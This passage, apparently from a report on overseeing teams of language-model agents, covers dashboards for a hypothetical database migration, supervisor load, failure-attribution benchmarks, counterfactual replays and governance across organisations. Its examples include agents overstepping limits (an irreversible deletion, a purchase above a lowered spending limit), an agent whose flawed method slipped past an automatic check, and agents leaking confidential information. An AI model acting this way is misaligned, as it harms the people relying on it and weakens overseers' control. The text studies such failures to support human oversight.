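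Similarly, an overseer of the migration who sees 3% of the rows missing on Wednesday might order the agents to copy the whole database again. That could interrupt a second attempt that was about to fix the problem, and leave the agents working from two sets of instructions. But waiting for the team to settle is safe only while its mistakes can be undone, and on Thursday night one of them will be irreversible.

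The overseer can avoid this dilemma by holding the deletion without redirecting any agents. The other thirty-nine agents keep working, the second attempt finishes, and the company pays for another day or two of storage. A display should therefore have a control for holding a single action, separate from the controls for giving agents new instructions.

### How many agents can one person serve?

Designers of human-robot teams have a simple estimate for this, called fan-out. Suppose an agent can safely run for 20 minutes without attention and then needs a person for 4 minutes. While it runs, the person can serve 20/4 = 5 others, so the total is

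fan-out = 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents.

This is an upper limit because six agents at 4 minutes each fill the whole 24-minute cycle. If one intervention takes longer than expected, the next agent waits longer than is safe. Hussein and Abbass describe a more realistic model that treats the supervisor as a server working through a queue, and they report that frequent switching between tasks makes people slower and more prone to error. If the person needs 2 minutes to remember what each agent was doing, an intervention takes 6 minutes and the estimate drops to 20/6 + 1, or about four agents.

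Fan-out does not account for joint facts. It depends on how long each agent can run before its own work suffers, and the backup, checking and cleanup agents all work well without help. If each could run for a full day between 4-minute checks, one person could supervise 1,440/4 + 1 = 361 such agents by the formula. The payments would still disappear on Thursday night. The formula treats each agent separately, but whether it is safe to ignore the backup agent depends on what the cleanup agent is about to do.

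Hiring more supervisors to stay within the limit can make joint facts harder to find. At six agents per person, the forty agents need seven supervisors. If the company assigns the agents at random, with five people taking six each and two taking five, the three crucial agents have a 1.2% chance of sharing a supervisor. Otherwise, the supervisors have to share what they know, and people tend to discuss what they all already know.

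### From robots to language models

In the search experiment, all 20 robots ran the same program, so an operator mostly needed to know where each one was and whether it was working. The tablet showed each robot's position and colored working robots dark blue, disabled ones light blue and trapped ones yellow. Language-model agents differ in their instructions, in what they have read and in what they assume. Two agents can both be marked green on a display while one writes payment times in universal time and the other reads them as local time. The display would show that mismatch only if somebody had thought to check for it.

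The group decisions in the drone experiment were also easier to summarize. A collective settles on a site once about 30% of its drones, or 60 of them, support it, so one number can show the total support however many drones there are. The danger in the migration lies in how facts of different kinds relate to each other, and averaging across the agents would lose that relation.

Swarm experiments may also understate the importance of comprehension. In the study by Wattearachchi and colleagues, performance correlated with perception (−0.64) and projection (−0.60) but only weakly with comprehension (−0.32). An operator who can see the robots and the hazards on one map has little left to interpret, whereas in the migration the hard part is working out what the facts mean together.

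The idea that carries over best is organizing a display around the decision instead of the individual members. For drones, the decision is which site to choose, so the display summarizes each collective. For the migration, the decision is whether to let the deletion go ahead, so the display should bring together the facts relevant to that decision.

### What builders of agent teams want to see

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had each built a tool or prototype that used multiple language-model agents. Eight had technical jobs, and five were designers, product managers or similar.

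They disagreed about what to show and to whom. Some thought that developers needed every detail and that it was too early to show much to ordinary users. Another thought users would benefit more from a summary of the system's purpose and results. One wanted the display to match how the agents work, with a scrolling group chat for agents that converse and a diagram for agents that follow a business process. Another objected that the interface doesn't need to be a chat just because the agents talk to each other.

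A chat window would not have helped the migration's overseer, because the backup agent never mentioned the pause to anyone. One developer wanted a way to check, at any point, what information an agent is basing its decision on, which comes closer to what is needed. Checking the cleanup agent would have shown that it had seen neither the list of missing rows nor the date of the last backup.

The catch-22 in the title is that companies need transparency before they can rely on these systems for long, but they first want proof that the systems work, so they postpone transparency. One participant said developers usually start thinking about it when something goes wrong. That would be too late for the payments, because nothing visibly goes wrong until they have gone out. These are the opinions of builders at one company, and Naik and colleagues did not test whether any of the proposed displays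 helps people notice problems.

### Why experts check more than the result

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed how specialists in a computational biology laboratory check agents' work. The laboratory gives coding agents typical research tasks, then examines the results and logs. Passi also worked on the interview study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

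In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only by reviewing the agent's steps.

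In another case, an agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher first checked the results with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's front legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read because it shows the flies' behavior instead of the agent's activity.

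A fault may not show up even in a good plot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so data that passes between them can shift by one video frame. Every label is then attached to the wrong moment, though the code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible. The error comes from combining two conventions that each work alone, as with the two agents' time formats. An overseer who suspects such a mismatch has to check how data passes between the programs, for example by following one known frame through both.

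Passi and Singh conclude that displays should offer transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", showing the few signs that let someone recognize a failure in time to step in. They note that many displays instead show whatever is easiest for the system to provide, such as a scrolling log of tool calls. Their cases show what experts look for, but not how well anyone would do under time pressure, because the laboratory doesn't supervise its agents live.

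### More to review than people can read

Even a small task can produce a lot of text. In an example from Passi and Singh, someone asked Magentic-One's five agents which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The forty migration logs come to 4 million tokens by Wednesday evening, or roughly 3 million words, which would take more than 200 hours to read at the same speed.

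People who face such volumes fall behind, and Reid and colleagues describe several ways in which their scrutiny also weakens. With automation bias, they trust the system's output and stop forming their own view of the situation. With decision fatigue, they approve one request after another until approval becomes a reflex. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. Better agents can make this worse. Passi and Singh point out that people easily become complacent when a system is nearly always right.

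Having too little to do is also a problem. Hussein and Abbass report that people with a very low workload drift "out of the loop" and become less able to step in when automation fails. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people to keep them engaged and in practice.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. The company tracks how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how many they approve per hour and how often they reject or escalate them. If the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing down or pausing agents is often better for joint facts, because adding reviewers divides the information among more people.

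The other remedy is to send people fewer requests. If the forty agents take 200 actions each, reviewing every action for 30 seconds would take 67 hours. If only 1% of the actions are irreversible or otherwise risky, reviewing just those for five minutes each would take under seven hours. Reid and colleagues recommend that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review the rest.

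In the migration, this rule would require a person to approve the deletion but not the pause. The approval request needs to include whatever other agents have done that could make the deletion harmful, because a tired reviewer would approve a request that said only "Delete old table after migration?"

### A display for the migration

The display can put the current conclusion at the top of the screen: "Thursday's deletion would destroy 3% of the payment records." Below it come the three conditions that the overseer identified on Monday, with the evidence for each:

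| Condition | State | Evidence | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent will delete the old table | Yes, on Thursday night, whatever happens to the second attempt | The cleanup agent's instructions | Wednesday, 18:00 |
| The new server lacks some of its rows | Yes, 3% | A new comparison of the two databases | Wednesday, 17:50 |
| A backup contains those rows | No, the last one finished before Monday's pause | The backup service's list of copies | Wednesday, 18:00 |

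The table supports perception by listing the facts, and the sentence above it supports comprehension by explaining what they mean. For projection, a timeline shows the second copying attempt, the deletion, and the latest time at which someone can still put the deletion on hold. If the second attempt has no scheduled time, the timeline should make that obvious.

Each piece of evidence links to the original record, so the overseer can check it without searching forty logs. A condition that nobody has checked recently should appear as "unknown", never as "safe". Otherwise, a failed query to the backup service would look the same as a safe result.

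The overseer also needs a quick check that doesn't depend on the monitor's reasoning, like the plot of the fly's legs. A chart could show how many payments were taken each day and how many of those are stored in more than one place. The two lines should match, but here they separate on Monday. Anyone can see that something happened that day without knowing that an agent paused the backups.

The forty agents can go further down the screen, grouped by the data they affect, with an optional graph of which agents contacted which. Passi and Singh recommend adapting the detail to the user. A database engineer may want to see the commands, while a manager who has to approve the deletion needs the conclusion and someone to call.

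All of this relies on a question that somebody wrote in advance. For dangers that nobody anticipated, the display could include two lists, one of things that agents have switched off and not switched back on, and one of planned actions that nobody can undo. A person who saw the backups on the first list and the deletion on the second might well ask whether one affected the other. The lists would have to stay short, because an overseer who sees sixty entries every day will soon stop reading them.

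If several people share the work, each also needs to see what the others have done. The students in Patel and colleagues' experiment could reserve an object, and their partners then saw a red icon on it. Similarly, if one overseer holds the deletion, everyone should see on the display who held it and why, so that nobody releases it by mistake.

The controls matter as much as the information. Reid and colleagues insist that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow or revoke its access to tools. Here, the main button puts the deletion on hold, and the cleanup agent must not be able to bypass it. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody responds by Thursday night. For an irreversible action, the safer default is to wait. If the overseer has gone home, the company then pays for an extra day of storage instead of losing its payment records.

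## Tracing a failure to the agents that caused it

Suppose nobody pauses the deletion, and the cleanup agent deletes the old table on Thursday night. On Friday morning, the company finds that it has lost 3% of its payment records. It wants to find out which agents caused the loss so that it can fix the system before the next migration, a task researchers call failure attribution. Agent-level attribution identifies the agent responsible for a failed run, and step-level attribution identifies the action that caused the failure. Step-level attribution is harder because one agent may take dozens of actions, but it gives the people fixing the system a better idea of where to start.

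### The counterfactual test

Most definitions rely on a counterfactual test, which asks whether the run would have succeeded if one step had been different. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) expresses this formally. Let τ be a failed run, and let R(τ, t) be the run that results if the agent acting at step t takes the ideal action instead. The steps whose correction would have rescued the run form the set

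K(τ) = { t : τ fails and R(τ, t) succeeds }.

The decisive step is the earliest one in K, and the responsible agent is the one that took it.

If K is empty, there is no decisive step. Suppose one agent enters the wrong amounts in a financial report and another enters the wrong dates. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves the report wrong, so neither step is in K.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose an agent makes up a fact, and two steps later a verifier fails to catch it. Under this rule the verifier is responsible, because the run could still have succeeded until then, whereas the first definition attributes the failure to the agent that made up the fact.

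### How often models find the right step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, was the starting point for measuring how well language models trace a failure to the agent and step that caused it. It contains 184 failed runs, each labeled by human experts with the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o originally named the right agent in 51% to 54% of cases and the right step in about 13%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best step-level score at the time was about 14%.

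*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for newer models. The short traces average 9 steps and come from teams that software assembled for each task. The long traces average 29 steps and come from Magentic-One, which has a hand-designed team.

| Model | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
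|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The best scores are far above those of 2025, but even the best model misses the decisive step in about half of the short traces and three fifths of the long ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long traces, so one long trace changes a score by almost four percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The study also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

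Models name the right agent more often in long traces, probably because Magentic-One always has the same few agents, and some of them fail much more often than others. A model can therefore do fairly well by naming the agent that fails most often, but this doesn't help it find the faulty step.

Zheng and colleagues also investigated whether small models fail at this task because they don't detect the failing step or because they don't report it. They ran seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the traces and recorded their internal activations at the end of each step. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize the failing step from these activations. With the largest model, Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the failing step in 14% of short traces, while the probe found it in 48%. The probe beat the best prompting method for all seven models, on both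 short and long traces.

This comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from labeled failures while the prompted models saw none. Some of its success may come from learning what failures in this benchmark usually look like. A second experiment gives better evidence that the models themselves can use the information. Zheng and colleagues identified the parts of each model that focus on the failing step and the parts that determine its answer, then fed the signal from the first into the second. They call this grafting. It raised Qwen 7B's score on short traces from 14% to 30% and, like the probe, beat the best prompting method in every case. But an overseer can use grafting only on a model whose internals are accessible, and on short traces every grafted model still scored below all five large models in the table.

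### What difference the inputs make

The traces in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute 21% or more of the benchmark's failures from outputs alone. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, to measure how much the missing information matters.

TraceElephant contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems. Magentic-One produced 91 of the failures, Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85, and SWE-Agent produced 44. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, so Chen and colleagues treat its planning and tool-use components as the units to blame. A program between each system and its language model recorded every request and response. For each step, the trace contains the agent's name, its complete input, its output and any tool logs. Each trace also has metadata about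 the whole run, including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

Three experienced developers labeled the failures. Before they discussed any cases, their agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed.

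Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on these failures in several ways. In one, the model read the whole trace at once. In another, which they call agentic, it could look up any step's input and output.

| What the model could read | Agent, all at once | Step, all at once | Agent, agentic | Step, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
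| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

When both inputs and metadata were missing, the agentic method's step-level accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. This is the best evidence that a company should opt in to recording inputs. OpenTelemetry's default settings would give an investigator even less information than the bottom row, because they also omit the agents' outputs.

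Even with complete records, GPT-4o was wrong about the decisive step 70% of the time. In these tests, it also had the correct answer to the original task or the results of software tests, which an overseer often won't have. Without them, its accuracy fell from 30% to 26%. In Magentic-One's traces, GPT-4o found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as a bad plan, may have no visible effect until much later.

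### From a suspicion to a tested cause

An investigator can't tell from a trace alone which earlier events caused a failure and which only preceded it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an earlier study that found that failures to verify work are also frequent in successful runs. Someone who finds a skipped check in a failed trace may therefore blame something that usually does no harm. To find out whether the skipped check caused the failure, the investigator has to run the system again with that step changed.

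Before anyone restarts or cleans up the system, the overseer should save the agents' inputs, the files and data they used, and the model versions and settings. Without these, nobody can recreate the situation in which an agent made its decision.

The next job is to build a dependency graph, which links each step to the earlier steps it relied on. *ASCon* (2026) gives a language model rules for building one from a trace. A step may depend on several others, and the graph must include the steps that defined the problem or assigned the tasks. If one agent's step depends on another's, the two agents are also linked. An overseer should include links through shared files and databases, because what one agent leaves there can cause another to fail. In a test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents had a success rate of 59% per bug when each began from a correctly reset codebase, but 37%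 when they inherited the results of earlier work.

The graph helps the overseer identify steps that may have caused the failure. ErrorProbe, a method described in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), starts from the visible symptom and traces its dependencies backward. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector on successful runs and uses it to select the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run. A language model then reads only those steps, the steps that invoked them and the steps they invoked. Combining this with an existing attribution method raised accuracy on Who&When from 63% to 72% for identifying the responsible agent and from 42% to 50% for identifying the step.

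This result is consistent with the finding that models need full records. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall as traces get longer, so the company should record everything and have the model read only a selection. But the filter that makes the selection might discard all three steps that led to the lost payments, because those steps look routine.

The overseer can then test each candidate by replaying the run with one change. In Chen and colleagues' version, a model proposes up to three candidates and predicts what the agent would have done without each suspected mistake. When the replay reaches the step with the suspected mistake, software changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake, and the model checks whether the next three steps match its prediction. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct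 identifications across 220 failures, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 65.9% to 66.7%.

The gain may be small partly because the replay stops so early. Chen and colleagues chose three steps because longer replays vary more and because some systems fail even after a correction. A replay this short can show that the agents' behavior improved, but not that the run would have succeeded. For example, three steps after Monday's pause, the migration would look healthy even if the backups weren't running.

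Finally, the overseer has to repeat each replay, because the same agents can act differently from the same starting point. Suppose the original setup fails in 60% of replays and a corrected one fails in 20%. A single success after the correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, since the original setup succeeds 40% of the time. The overseer needs about 23 replays of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing three candidates against an unchanged version would take about 92 replays.

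### Making the replay faithful

A replay can differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original run. The replay differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the problem.

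The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, all 24 cases matched the original. An overseer should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run, because replays can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. The final grade was the same in every case, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

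The overseer also has to decide whether to change what an agent read or what happened. If a replay removes the pause from the backup agent's history but leaves the backup service switched off, the payments are still lost. To test whether the pause mattered, the replay has to start before the pause, or restore the backups as well as remove the pause from the history.

Replaying actions with real side effects is harder still. Shah's tests use simulated tools and leave real ones out of scope. An exact replay of the migration would need a copy of the old table, which the company does not have, since it could have used one to recover the lost payments. The company would have to use invented payments and make sure that the copying failed for the same rows.

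### Is there one true cause?

Who&When and TraceElephant are both built on the assumption that each failure has one decisive step. Kim and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They had three experts independently examine 289 logs from Magentic-One and Captain-Agent and mark every step they thought helped cause the failure. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on each long log. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, only two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%.

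According to In and colleagues, this happens because experts have different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first and count writing code instead as a mistake, while another accepts either approach.

Failures may still have a true cause even though the experts disagreed. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and In and colleagues deliberately gave them no guiding perspective. TraceElephant's annotators, who shared a definition and chose one step each, agreed fairly well. The experts were also judging both whether a different action would have rescued the run and whether the agent should have acted differently. The first question is factual, and replays can help settle it. The second depends on what the agent's job was, and experts can disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts.

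In and colleagues also conclude that models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested, because those benchmarks marked reasonable answers as wrong. They had each model attribute every failure three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs, where random guessing scored 0.31, but only 0.44 on long logs, where guessing scored 0.13. The conclusion is convincing for short logs, but long logs are evidently still difficult.

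Combining models from different families worked better than running one model repeatedly, and raised the best score on long logs to 0.50. An overseer could do the same and start by replaying the steps most models flag.

Another way to avoid disputed labels is to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the errors that turn success into failure. This produced 12,326 failures with reliable labels. Because each failure has one injected error, the benchmark doesn't test how well a method handles failures that arise from several reasonable steps.

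### When three reasonable steps share the cause

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why attribution may fail. The record may be incomplete, in which case the company needs better logging. It may be complete but hard to interpret, in which case graphs, filters and replays can help. Or the cause may be diffuse, meaning that the failure can be attributed only to the agents as a group. Better records would make a diffuse cause easier to recognize, but they would not identify a single agent responsible for the failure.

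Three agents contributed to the loss of the payments. The backup agent paused the backups without arranging to restart them, the checking agent listed the missing rows without warning the cleanup agent, and the cleanup agent deleted the rows without checking whether they had been copied. Any one of these omitted steps would have saved the payments, so all three actions pass the counterfactual test, though each was reasonable given what the agent had seen.

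Which agent was responsible depends on the definition. The earliest of the three steps was the pause, which would make the backup agent responsible. The step that made the loss inevitable was the deletion, which would make the cleanup agent responsible. Someone who thinks the checking agent should have warned the others would choose Wednesday's list.

Replays don't settle which agents caused a failure either. Shah's method re-runs a step and everything after it many times, and measures how much the chance of failure falls. Suppose each of the three agents makes the unsafe choice in half of the replays, independently of the others, and the company loses payments only if all three do.

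| Where the replay starts | Chance of losing payments | Fall from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's pause | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| An unrelated edit to the documentation on Tuesday | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Wednesday's list | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Thursday's deletion | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The documentation edit appears to matter because the replay also gives the checking and cleanup agents another chance to choose safely. Shah avoids this mistake by choosing the "point of commitment", the latest step that still has an effect. Here, that step is the deletion, so the method again identifies one agent and leaves out the other two.

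Shah also offers a way to share responsibility, the Shapley value. It starts with all three choices open, fixes them one at a time at what the agents really did, and records how much each raises the chance of a loss. The first raises it from 1/8 to 1/4, the second to 1/2 and the third to 1. Averaged over every possible order, each step's share is

(1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2) / 3 = 7/24 ≈ 0.29,

and the three shares add up to the total effect of 7/8. In an artificial test where two steps had to go wrong together, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each. Shah checked the method only against artificial cases like this, so it's unclear how well it works on real teams.

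Joint causes may be common. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that failures in complex tasks often come from several compounding errors, and it therefore looks for a set of steps instead of one. *AUDITA* (2026) studied teams in which some agents solve problems and another, the aggregator, combines their answers. Across three sets of incidents, 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 had both a solver and the aggregator as causes. These figures depend heavily on the definition, because *AUDITA* counts an aggregator as a cause whenever it had a declared duty that would have prevented the harm. In the migration, nobody had a duty to confirm that a backup existed before the deletion. (Which company must answer for a loss is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

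The company also can't tell from equal shares what to change. The cleanup agent was instructed to delete the table whether or not the second attempt had happened, so it would probably do so in almost every replay. Re-running its decision would then show almost no effect, and the point of commitment would move back to Wednesday. To find out whether the instruction mattered, the overseer has to replay the week with a different one, such as the earlier rule against deleting anything until a fresh comparison shows no missing rows. If that saves the payments, the company can adopt the rule without deciding which agent to blame.

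## Overseeing agents that belong to different organisations

To replay the migration, the company needs every agent's logs, inputs and settings, which it has because it owns all forty agents. When agents from two companies make a deal, each company has only its own agents' records, and may have good commercial or legal reasons not to share them with the other. A joint fact can then stay hidden even if both companies log everything and read their logs carefully.

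### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance any two interacting agents are guaranteed to share. Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organizations accept common rules, which they negotiate themselves or take from a party such as an online marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure where nobody has authority over all of them, so standards are voluntary and some agents may not follow them.

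A company can easily misjudge which tier it is in. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't govern. Two divisions of one company can also be in the federated tier if neither has authority over the other's agents.

### A purchase between two companies

This example extends one from Reid and colleagues. After losing its payment records, the company wants a second set of backups in a different place. On Monday it authorizes a buying agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace, where the agent negotiates with a storage provider's selling agent. On Wednesday a manager realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access-control system. The buying agent checked its limit only at the start, so on Thursday it agrees to pay $15,000.

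A worse fault in the deal is that both sets of backups will be in the same building, where one fire could destroy them all. The company keeps the address of its existing backups secret for security, and the storage provider rents its space from another firm whose identity it treats as a trade secret.

| Record | Buyer | Seller | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spending limit and Wednesday's change | Yes | No | No |
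| The offers and the acceptance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The address of the existing backups | Yes | No | No |
| The address of the new storage | No | Yes | No |

The buyer can discover the overspending on its own by comparing its access-control records with its agent's log. Neither company can discover the shared building on its own, because each has only one of the two addresses.

Tracing doesn't help much. The buying agent's software can attach a trace identifier to its messages, but the seller's software may discard it and start a new trace. Even if the seller keeps the identifier, the seller's spans go to its own collector, which the buyer can't search. Somebody with both sets of spans could match them, but still wouldn't find the addresses unless the agents had looked them up during the negotiation.

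Who could find the problem, and who could do something about it, depends on the tier:

| Tier | Who could find the shared building | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The organization's own overseer, from both agents' records | The same overseer, who can stop either agent |
| Federated governance | The marketplace, if its rules require both companies to report their addresses | The marketplace can suspend the order, and each company can stop its own agent |
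| Open environment | Nobody, unless one company chooses to tell the other its address | Each company can stop only its own agent |

Once the deal is final, the buyer can't reverse it alone. The buyer needs the seller's cooperation, a dispute process or a court, all of which are far slower than the agents.

### Why the agents may not find it themselves

The buying agent could ask where the new storage is, but experiments suggest that it might not, and that it would probably accept whatever answer it got. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organizations. Each agent had private documents, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. Agents often contacted nobody unless their instructions named documents that another agent held. The researchers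 found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

The agents also revealed information they should have kept private. Buying agents routinely disclosed their spending policies to sellers. In one dispute over a service failure, the vendor's agent disclosed confidential information about the cause. An overseer who compared only the two final records would have missed this, because the two sides filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten checks on the outcome.

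Shekkizhar and colleagues relied on automated tagging for much of their analysis, so they may have missed exceptions. They also make no claim about how often each failure occurs. Still, the results give a company little reason to expect its agents to check facts across an organisational boundary unless a rule requires it.

### Shared identities

A shared identity system gives each agent a credential that anyone can check, naming the company responsible for the agent. It also lets companies sign their logs with a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a key can produce. Once the seller has handed over a signed log, it can't substitute another version without the buyer noticing. The signature shows that the log came from the seller, but the log could still be false.

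Without such a system, an overseer may not know how many independent parties it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. When many agents there agree, one person could control all of them.

Identities reduce privacy somewhat, because other companies can link an agent's deals to its owner and might work out how much storage a competitor buys. They also need an issuer that everyone trusts, which open environments don't have. Canceling a credential is difficult in open environments because nobody is in contact with everyone who might check it. Even with perfect identities, the buyer would learn only who the seller is, not where the storage is.

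### Agreed message formats

Two companies can agree on what their agents' messages must contain. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a format in which agents with different owners include the context behind every consequential action, so that an auditor can reconstruct what each party knew and when.

A format can also fix which version of an offer a decision refers to. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, point out that a company may check one version of an offer while its agent accepts a later one. Separate logs can record both events without connecting them. Suppose the storage provider offers space in its own building and the buyer's security team approves. A revised offer then moves the storage to an "equivalent facility", and the buyer's agent accepts it. In Eberhardt and Habiba's design, the signed acceptance contains a fingerprint of the exact offer accepted, so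 anyone can see that it differs from the offer the security team approved.

Confidentiality limits how much such a record can show. Eberhardt and Habiba work through a case in which an airline books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. No hotel may see another's terms, so each can read only the part of the shared record that covers its own exchange with the airline. Only the airline can put the three deals together.

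Their design uses the AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky and has no access controls for individual records. Anyone who can reach one of its relay servers can read everything the server carries, and deleting a record doesn't remove the copies others have kept. Even a message that contains only approved fields can leak information. If the airline's counter-offer to one hotel depends on the other hotels' prices, that hotel can learn something about those prices from the offer. Eberhardt and Habiba built a working sandbox, but they didn't measure whether shared records help more than ordinary messages with equally good logging.

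The organisations also need to agree on what each field means. If the storage form has a box labelled "separate location", the buyer may take it to mean a different building and the seller a different room.

### A trusted party that joins the records

The marketplace, or an auditor that both companies trust, could collect the two addresses and report only whether they match. This would reveal the shared building, but it would also put both companies' secrets in one place. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a coordinator that checks messages and adds them to a log. Signatures and linked entries make it harder for the coordinator to alter the log unnoticed, but someone still has to run the coordinator securely.

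The companies can avoid giving the auditor their addresses by agreeing on a secret key and mixing it into hashes of the addresses. An auditor without the key can compare the hashes and learn nothing else. If the hashes didn't include a key, the auditor could hash the address of every known data center and look for a match. The auditor must not pass one company's hash to the other, because the other company has the key and could try every address.

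The answer itself still reveals some information. Suppose the buyer thinks that the new storage is equally likely to be in any of 200 buildings. The answer "different" rules out one of them, which gives the buyer log₂(200/199) ≈ 0.007 bits. The answer "same" reveals the address completely, which is log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits. The buyer cannot learn that the backups share a building without also learning where the seller's storage is. The auditor should also limit the number of comparisons, since a dishonest buyer could otherwise submit one address after another until it found a match.

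A comparison this narrow protects privacy well, but it can miss related dangers. For example, if the backups were in two buildings that depend on the same power line, the auditor would report that the addresses differ and miss the shared risk.

### Sharing patterns without customer data

Companies can train a shared detector for recurring harms without pooling their records. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested this with 13 financial institutions. It used federated learning, in which a model is sent to each institution and trained on the data there, so customer records don't have to leave. The test used ten million artificial transactions, and the model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. In a separate experiment, the institutions checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with each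 other in real time.

The fraud result is promising, but Swift's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates or mention false alarms. Twice as effective could mean going from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions, which would be a better test.

Federated learning protects privacy much better than a central database does. But a trained model can retain traces of individual records, which is a reason to use it with other protections, as Swift did. Like clustering, federated learning would miss the shared building, because this combination occurs only once.

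| Remedy | Privacy given up | Main cost | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identities | Who owns each agent and which deals it makes | An issuer that everyone trusts | What each company knows |
| Agreed message formats | Whatever the fields require, and what others can infer from prices | Agreement on the fields and their meanings | Facts that have no field |
| A trusted party | The records it collects, or only the answer if it compares keyed hashes | A secure central service | Anything that nobody asks it to compare |
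| Shared patterns | Possible traces of customer data in the model | Joint training among competitors | Rare combinations and new kinds of harm |

The trusted party is the best choice for the storage purchase because it can answer the one question that matters and needs only two short messages to do so.

### Coordination transparency

Jeremiah Bohr argues that governance designed for human decisions fails when important outcomes emerge from coordination among machines. Interfaces then give people an illusion of control while the agents coordinate beyond their reach. Bohr's alternative, "coordination transparency", is to observe and steer the interactions between agents as they happen. It has four components, which could take the following forms in the storage purchase:

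- **Interaction logging:** the marketplace records every offer and reply.
- **Live coordination monitoring:** a monitor reads these messages during the negotiation.
- **Intervention hooks:** the marketplace can suspend the order.
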